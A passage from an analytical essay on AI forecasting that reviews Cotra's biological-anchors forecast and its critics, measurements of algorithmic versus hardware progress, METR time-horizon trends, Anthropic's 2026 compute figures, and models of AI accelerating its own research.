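Yudkowsky had anticipated this. The limit holds only if the gigantic model would work, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since gone much further, although their developers combined scaling with other kinds of training. He conceded that there was "some justice" in the complaint that he had called the estimate both uninformative and too late. Cotra's forecast was fairly safe as a limit, but she also gave 2050 as her best guess, which could be too early or too late.

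A later criticism supports Yudkowsky on the role of knowledge. Cotra had estimated the gap between brains and machines partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* quotes David Schneider-Joseph as observing that most such comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later. They therefore contain little information about how good AI algorithms were in 2020.

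### The audit of the inputs

Tom Davidson extended the method in his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*. In his model, AI systems take over the easier research tasks first, which speeds up work on the remaining ones. Solomonoff had put a similar feedback into equations in 1985. Davidson's change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, which moved its forecast date to about 2030. In February 2026 Scott Alexander applied the same figures to Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra's and Davidson's inputs implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was about 10.7-fold. Training compute alone had grown 3.6-fold a year, and better algorithms had made each operation about three times as productive every year.

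The forecast's largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but they improved by about 200%. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, her main source, had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers had been working directly on one narrow problem with a clear score. According to Alexander, later research showed that algorithms improve fastest on hard tasks at the frontier, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

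The table repeats the simplified calculation with different inputs.

| Inputs | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.5 times | 2044 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 16 months, as with AlexNet | 3.1 times | 2039 |
| Algorithms three times as productive every year | 5.6 times | 2032 |
| The same, with training compute growing 3.6 times a year | 10.8 times | 2030 |

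Cotra's adjustment to the AlexNet figure accounts for five years of delay, and the remaining error in algorithms accounts for another seven. Faster growth in spending would not have changed the 2044 date by itself, because spending reaches its ceiling before then anyway and the rest of the wait is for cheaper chips and better algorithms. The last row also requires a single training run in 2030 costing about $200 billion, or about $20 billion with Cotra's revised estimate from 2022, in which a dollar buys almost ten times as much computation.

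Her other inputs held up well, especially compared with those of other forecasters. In 2022, 169 people took part in a tournament, including 80 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
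| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that a transformative model is affordable by 2030 | 8% | 3% |
| By 2050 | 46% | 20% |

The superforecasters were closer on algorithms but much too low on spending, and some of their forecasts were already wrong by 2023. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in August 2022.

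Cotra had tested how much different inputs could change the result and concluded that a plausible median lay between 2040 and 2080, which excludes Crox's 2030. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research identified one reason for this in 2022. Cotra used ranges for the compute required but single values for trends such as the price of compute. A range for algorithmic progress would have given early dates a higher probability.

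### Reasoning at run time

Alexander thinks these corrections vindicate the structure of the forecast because compute did drive progress, developers could measure better algorithms as a multiple of compute, and no new kind of AI made the calculation irrelevant. He adds that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the result.

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, one writer argued that the method had failed and that Yudkowsky's forecast had been much better. Averaging helps with several noisy measurements of the same thing, but Cotra was averaging rival theories, and the average means little if all of them are wrong. The writer thought an estimate made up mostly of computation by worms should have made her doubt the reasoning behind the others. David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, had also aimed his main criticism at its "ecumenical" approach in *Roodman's thoughts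 on biological anchors*.

The reply's other argument was about models that reason at length before they answer, which use more compute each time they run. It estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with at most about ten times the compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last. GPT-5 was still much more capable than GPT-4. In Cotra's model, effective training compute alone determines when a model becomes transformative. If a developer can get some of the same ability by letting a smaller model reason for longer, transformative AI no longer requires one fixed amount of training compute.

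Alexander accepts that the trend bent around 2024, but thinks the bend is too small to matter over the twelve orders of magnitude the forecast covers. Another LessWrong commenter estimated that reasoning at run time provided about two years of nearly free progress, and expected further gains to be limited because long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. If that estimate is right, run-time reasoning explains only a small part of an error of about twenty years.

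A defender can count reasoning at run time as one more algorithmic improvement, and the calculation then works again. But "algorithmic progress" then covers every gain that did not come from hardware, and a forecaster would have to guess its future rate without knowing what the improvements will be. This weakness in the forecast's structure was Yudkowsky's point about knowledge. He gave "mixture of experts", a design in which a model uses only part of its network at a time, as an example of a possible surprise. He did not expect it to matter, but Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 4% of its parameters for each token.

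### What the time horizons add

Nobody can yet check the forecast against the event it predicted. When Alexander writes that a corrected date of 2030 "matches the current vibes", he is comparing one forecast with others.

Measurements of what models can do provide some independent evidence. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models by then reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR could check.

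The AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guessed that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development when its horizon was between a few weeks and a few months. At METR's rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to three working weeks in about eight months and to three working months in about 15, so AI would reach the threshold between mid-2027 and early 2028. Like Thompson's chess extrapolation, this one extends a measured ability instead of an estimate of the brain. But Thompson measured the skill he wanted to predict, whereas Alexander warns that a month of real work may correspond to a very different length on METR's graph.

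Alexander also uses these results to rule out the anchor with the shortest horizon, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds, yet the models are not transformative. This confuses Cotra's horizon, which is the length of the examples needed in training, with METR's, which is the length of the tasks a trained model can do. Cotra had said that skills learned on short examples might carry over to long tasks, so success on a 27-hour task is no evidence against the short-horizon anchor.

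The date when transformative AI arrives would help show which anchor was closest. If the largest training runs of 2026 take about 10^26 operations, and algorithms became three times as productive each year for six years, those runs are equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 operations with 2020 methods. If this effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it would reach the medium-horizon anchor, Cotra's favourite, around 2032. If transformative AI came in early 2028 instead, effective compute would be about 10^30. The medium-horizon anchor would then have been about 20,000 times too high, and the short-horizon one, which she gave 20%, about seven times too high.

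Crox's date of 2030 is also weaker evidence for the anchors than Alexander's account suggests, because besides changing the growth rates, Crox cut the compute required in Davidson's model from 10^36 to about 10^32 effective operations. At the corrected rate of growth, that cut alone makes the date almost four years earlier. He made it because he judged that AI systems could already do roughly 1% to 10% of the tasks in AI research, not because of any estimate of the brain's computing power.

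## How much recent progress came from hardware and how much from ideas

In the 1970s Moravec thought AI lacked computing power and McCarthy thought it lacked ideas, but neither could measure how much ideas contributed. Researchers can now do this roughly. Their results also matter for forecasting, since Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

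### Training compute, chips and budgets

In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues collected training-compute figures for 123 notable machine-learning systems. Until about 2010 the compute used to train such systems doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. After that it doubled about every six months. From late 2015 some companies trained models with 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has recently grown about fivefold a year. Other estimates are 3.6-fold or 4.1-fold, depending on the models and years covered.

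Cheaper chips supply only a small part of this growth. If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 1.4 times as much each year, or half a doubling. Fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings a year, so larger budgets must supply the other 1.8. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated spending directly in 2024 and found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or 1.3 doublings. By their figures, computing grew 4.1-fold a year, or two doublings, so larger budgets account for about 60% of the increase.

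Spending on training runs has been growing, whereas in the decades before 1990 the money spent on each machine fell about as fast as prices did. But if budgets grow 2.4-fold a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to $80 billion in five years, and few companies could sustain that growth for long.

### Holding performance fixed

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance, such as AlexNet's in Hernandez and Brown's study, and tracking how much the compute needed to reach it falls over time. "Algorithms" here means everything except the amount of compute, including the network's design, the training method and the choice of data.

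It is hard to find a measure of performance that lasts. Models master most tests within a year or two, and after that the scores no longer separate a good model from a better one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, on a single scale. They gave each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and looked for the values that best fitted

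score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on a test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2 they should score 31% and 79%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the scale can compare two models that have no test in common.

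Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute *F* with the equation *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, in which *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, since the models in a family share their data and methods and differ mainly in size. The average *k* was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds 0.39 to a model's capability. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as many operations, so the compute needed for a given capability fell to about a sixth each year.

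The same figures roughly divide recent progress between hardware and ideas. Leading models gained about 0.55 a year, of which algorithms supplied 0.30, or 54%. The other 0.25 is what compute growing 4.5-fold a year would add, which agrees well with the direct counts. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, larger budgets account for 35% of the total gain. The falling price of computing, on which Moravec and Kurzweil built their forecasts, then accounts for only about 11%.

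The split depends heavily on which LLaMA family sets *k*.

| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly fall in compute needed | Algorithms' share of the 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 55% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 73% |

Allowing for statistical error as well, Ho and colleagues estimated that the yearly fall was between nothing and 50-fold. Their method also counts as algorithmic progress any gain that training compute does not explain, including gains from letting a model reason for longer when it answers. It assumes that a better algorithm helps a small model as much as a large one, which Ho and colleagues doubted but had too little data to test.

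### Gains that appear only at scale

A study led by Ho estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained models to try to account for that gain one improvement at a time.

Researchers took a small transformer, changed one component at a time, such as the way the network keeps track of word order, and measured how much compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold because the gains overlapped. Adding published estimates for untested improvements, such as better training text, brought the total to about 76-fold, still 290 times smaller than the estimated 22,000-fold gain.

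They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the leading network for text before 2017, at several sizes from 1.6 million parameters to about 20 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformer. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

A gap like this widens with compute whenever one method gains more than another from each increase. Suppose an old method needs 16 times as much compute to halve its error and a new one needs 8 times as much. If both start at the same error with the same compute, a test at that point would show no difference. The new method would then need half as much compute as the old one to halve the error once and 1/32 as much to halve it five times.

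Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Multiple at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
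| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated on a log scale because the gains multiply. The top two rows add up to the 88% that depends on scale. At 10^16 operations, algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the decade, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would have given, so a researcher with a small budget would have concluded that better chips mattered more than better algorithms.

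Older evidence supports the same conclusion. Stockfish's lead over earlier chess programs shrinks on very slow machines. In 1962, Good repeated Fairthorne's warning that tests on small networks could mislead. The transformer also fits Sutton's argument that the winning methods are those that make the best use of more computation.

The rate of algorithmic progress is hard to measure because it depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with LSTMs and found that measured efficiency grew 63% a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same series had a constant twofold advantage, because only the models' size changed, not the method. An estimate of threefold or sixfold a year is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting method and scale.

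The strength of this work is that the researchers changed one thing at a time, which a statistical comparison of published models cannot do. Its main weakness is that the fitted curves begin at 10^16 operations, while the headline result extrapolates to about a million times that. Even at that scale, a factor of 6.5 remains unexplained. People have also put far more effort into finding good settings for large transformers than for large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better than the curve suggests. When the researchers made the difference between the two curves 25% larger or smaller, scale-dependent gains still made up most of the total.

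### Anthropic's account of its 2026 models

In December 2026 Anthropic published figures suggesting that recent progress came more from ideas than from hardware. Its chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. This count includes the training that follows the initial learning from text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026).

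Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train LLaMA-3.1-405B in 2024, and fivefold annual growth would have raised that to 9.5 × 10^26 by 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26, about a tenth of the projected figure or less. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish drew the same conclusion as Kaplan and said that compute had tracked the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders expected. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators of large developers lower their compute threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, because the higher one misses capable models.

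Kaplan's report of better models without much larger training runs is compatible with the link Gundlach and colleagues draw between better algorithms and scale, because a run can be large without being larger than last year's. Training a model with 5 × 10^25 operations takes nearly 4,000 times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues took as typical of 2023, so Anthropic may well be using methods that help only at that size.

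The figures also leave out the experiments that lead to a new method. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if an improvement shows its value only at scale, a shortage of compute makes it harder to discover as well as to use. Kaplan and McCandlish's own work is an example. In 2020 they and their colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, and recommended putting most of the increase into the model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model and text should grow together, and this correction is the 3.7-fold gain in the table. Researchers have since traced the 2020 mistake partly to the small size of the test models. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

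The two accounts also cover different kinds of training. Gundlach and colleagues judged models by how well they predicted text, and their data stopped at 2023. Kaplan explains that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated that the move to reasoning models, which reinforcement learning made possible, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute would have. If most of Anthropic's recent gains came from reinforcement learning, both accounts could be right.

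They do conflict on whether compute has to keep growing. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that what looks like steady algorithmic progress may be mostly the effect of growing compute budgets, in which case it would slow if budgets stopped growing. Anthropic's progress on fairly modest runs is the best evidence against this, but it is incomplete because the company has not said how much compute its experiments used. Its statement also covers only "most" of its models, and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's page, noted that the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. Training a small model with 2026 methods would settle the matter by showing how much of the gain remains.

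### Forecasts if compute slows

Growth in compute is likely to slow at some point because of the costs above, and Bengio and colleagues also mention energy and data as possible limits before 2030. Whether algorithms can improve without more compute matters most if that growth slows.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if research depended only on compute. Their model has two equations:

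*Y* = F(*AC*) and d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

*Y* is METR's time horizon, *C* the compute used for training, *A* the gain from better algorithms and *E* the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, the horizon depends on effective compute. In the second, more experiments speed up progress, and *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find as more are discovered. Eventually, algorithms improve *λ*/*β* times as fast as experimental compute grows. If *λ* and *β* are equal, a lab whose experimental compute grows fourfold a year improves its algorithms fourfold a year.

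This is the kind of formula Hanson asked Moravec for in 1998, although it leaves out the number of researchers. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and the horizon both grew at steady exponential rates. Under the two equations, their growth rates are therefore proportional, so if one rate halves, the other does too.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had been doubling every seven months. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, takes another 7.4 doublings, so the trend gets there in mid-2029. If compute had grown half as fast from the start, each doubling would take 14 months and the date would move to late 2033. Whitfill and colleagues also arrived at 2033 using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows only from about 2028 but then slows sharply. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the delay is seven years, because models reach a one-month horizon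 later and more of the wait falls in the slow period.

As a check, the researchers compared small and large models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The horizon rose with training compute at nearly the same rate in both, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation in 30 measurements. They called this evidence limited because it covers only two families and the curve flattens somewhat at the top.

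The time horizon has grown faster than the trend Whitfill and colleagues started from. If it had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, but METR's update that month, which used harder tasks, put it at 27 hours. The horizon was also doubling about twice as fast as the trend, which under their model implies that research compute was growing about twice as fast too. Otherwise, something besides compute was speeding up the research, a possibility they say their model leaves out.

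### AI systems as extra researchers

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour to the model, so that research progress depends on *E*^(1−*α*) × *L*^*α*, where *L* is the amount of research work and *α* its importance relative to compute. If AI systems do research, *L* can grow much faster than the number of people. The extra research work could partly replace additional chips, though the AI systems also need chips to run on.

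Nobody knows *α*, but the disagreement over it shows up in forecasts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* reports Anthropic's claim that doubling its overall progress through higher productivity would take an increase about ten times as large as the one it had observed. If the observed increase was fourfold, that means 40-fold. For 40 times the labour to only double progress, *α* would have to be about 0.19, which makes compute by far the more important input. The Redwood piece argues that a 40-fold increase would speed up progress much more than that. With *α* at 0.5, progress would be about six times as fast.

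METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at progress so far. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. They measured progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

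Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of it. If that share applies to the extra 90%, AI alone would have raised the pace by about 70%. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim, unless the productivity gain had grown enormously in the meantime.

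The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other developers. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the explanation for the faster progress.

An anonymous writer offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, suggesting that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. Progress at the frontier also doubled in speed around the middle of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI found the same speed-up, and Ho and colleagues put it at 1.95-fold from April 2024. Nobody credited coding agents with it, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's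 models showed no such change in 2024, but their progress sped up by about the same amount in late 2025.

METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. More time should make it easier to tell which explanation is right, because a new training method raises the pace of progress once, while AI systems that do research should keep raising it if they keep improving.

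Evidence from AI developers suggests that AI is speeding up their research, but it depends on strong assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers under every standard economic model he used. He assumed that a line of code was as useful and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with him, and AI systems can certainly produce verbose code.

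If AI labour can replace chips, each improvement in AI might speed up the next, as Good and Solomonoff had suggested. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that the outcome depends on a ratio *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. More efficient algorithms let the same chips do more research. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last, and if it is below 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips slows.

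Scale-dependence makes *r* look too high, because part of the measured gain came from extra compute that would be missing if the number of chips stayed fixed. Davidson thinks the distortion is small and gives a hypothetical example. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the later model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company had trained the 2026 model with only 10^25 operations, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, a gain of 2.5-fold.

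The gain, measured in doublings, falls by about a quarter. That is small compared with the errors in other estimates, but it would cut an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, which changes the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown. Davidson is also guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures needed to check his guess.

Some policy proposals rely on compute still being hard to replace. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 AI companies spend no more than 15% of their compute on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that this would delay a self-reinforcing acceleration in AI progress by a year. In their example disclosure, a company spends 64% of its compute on this research, so the cap would cut its research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute grew three- to fivefold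 a year, its research compute would return to the old level in 11 to 16 months.
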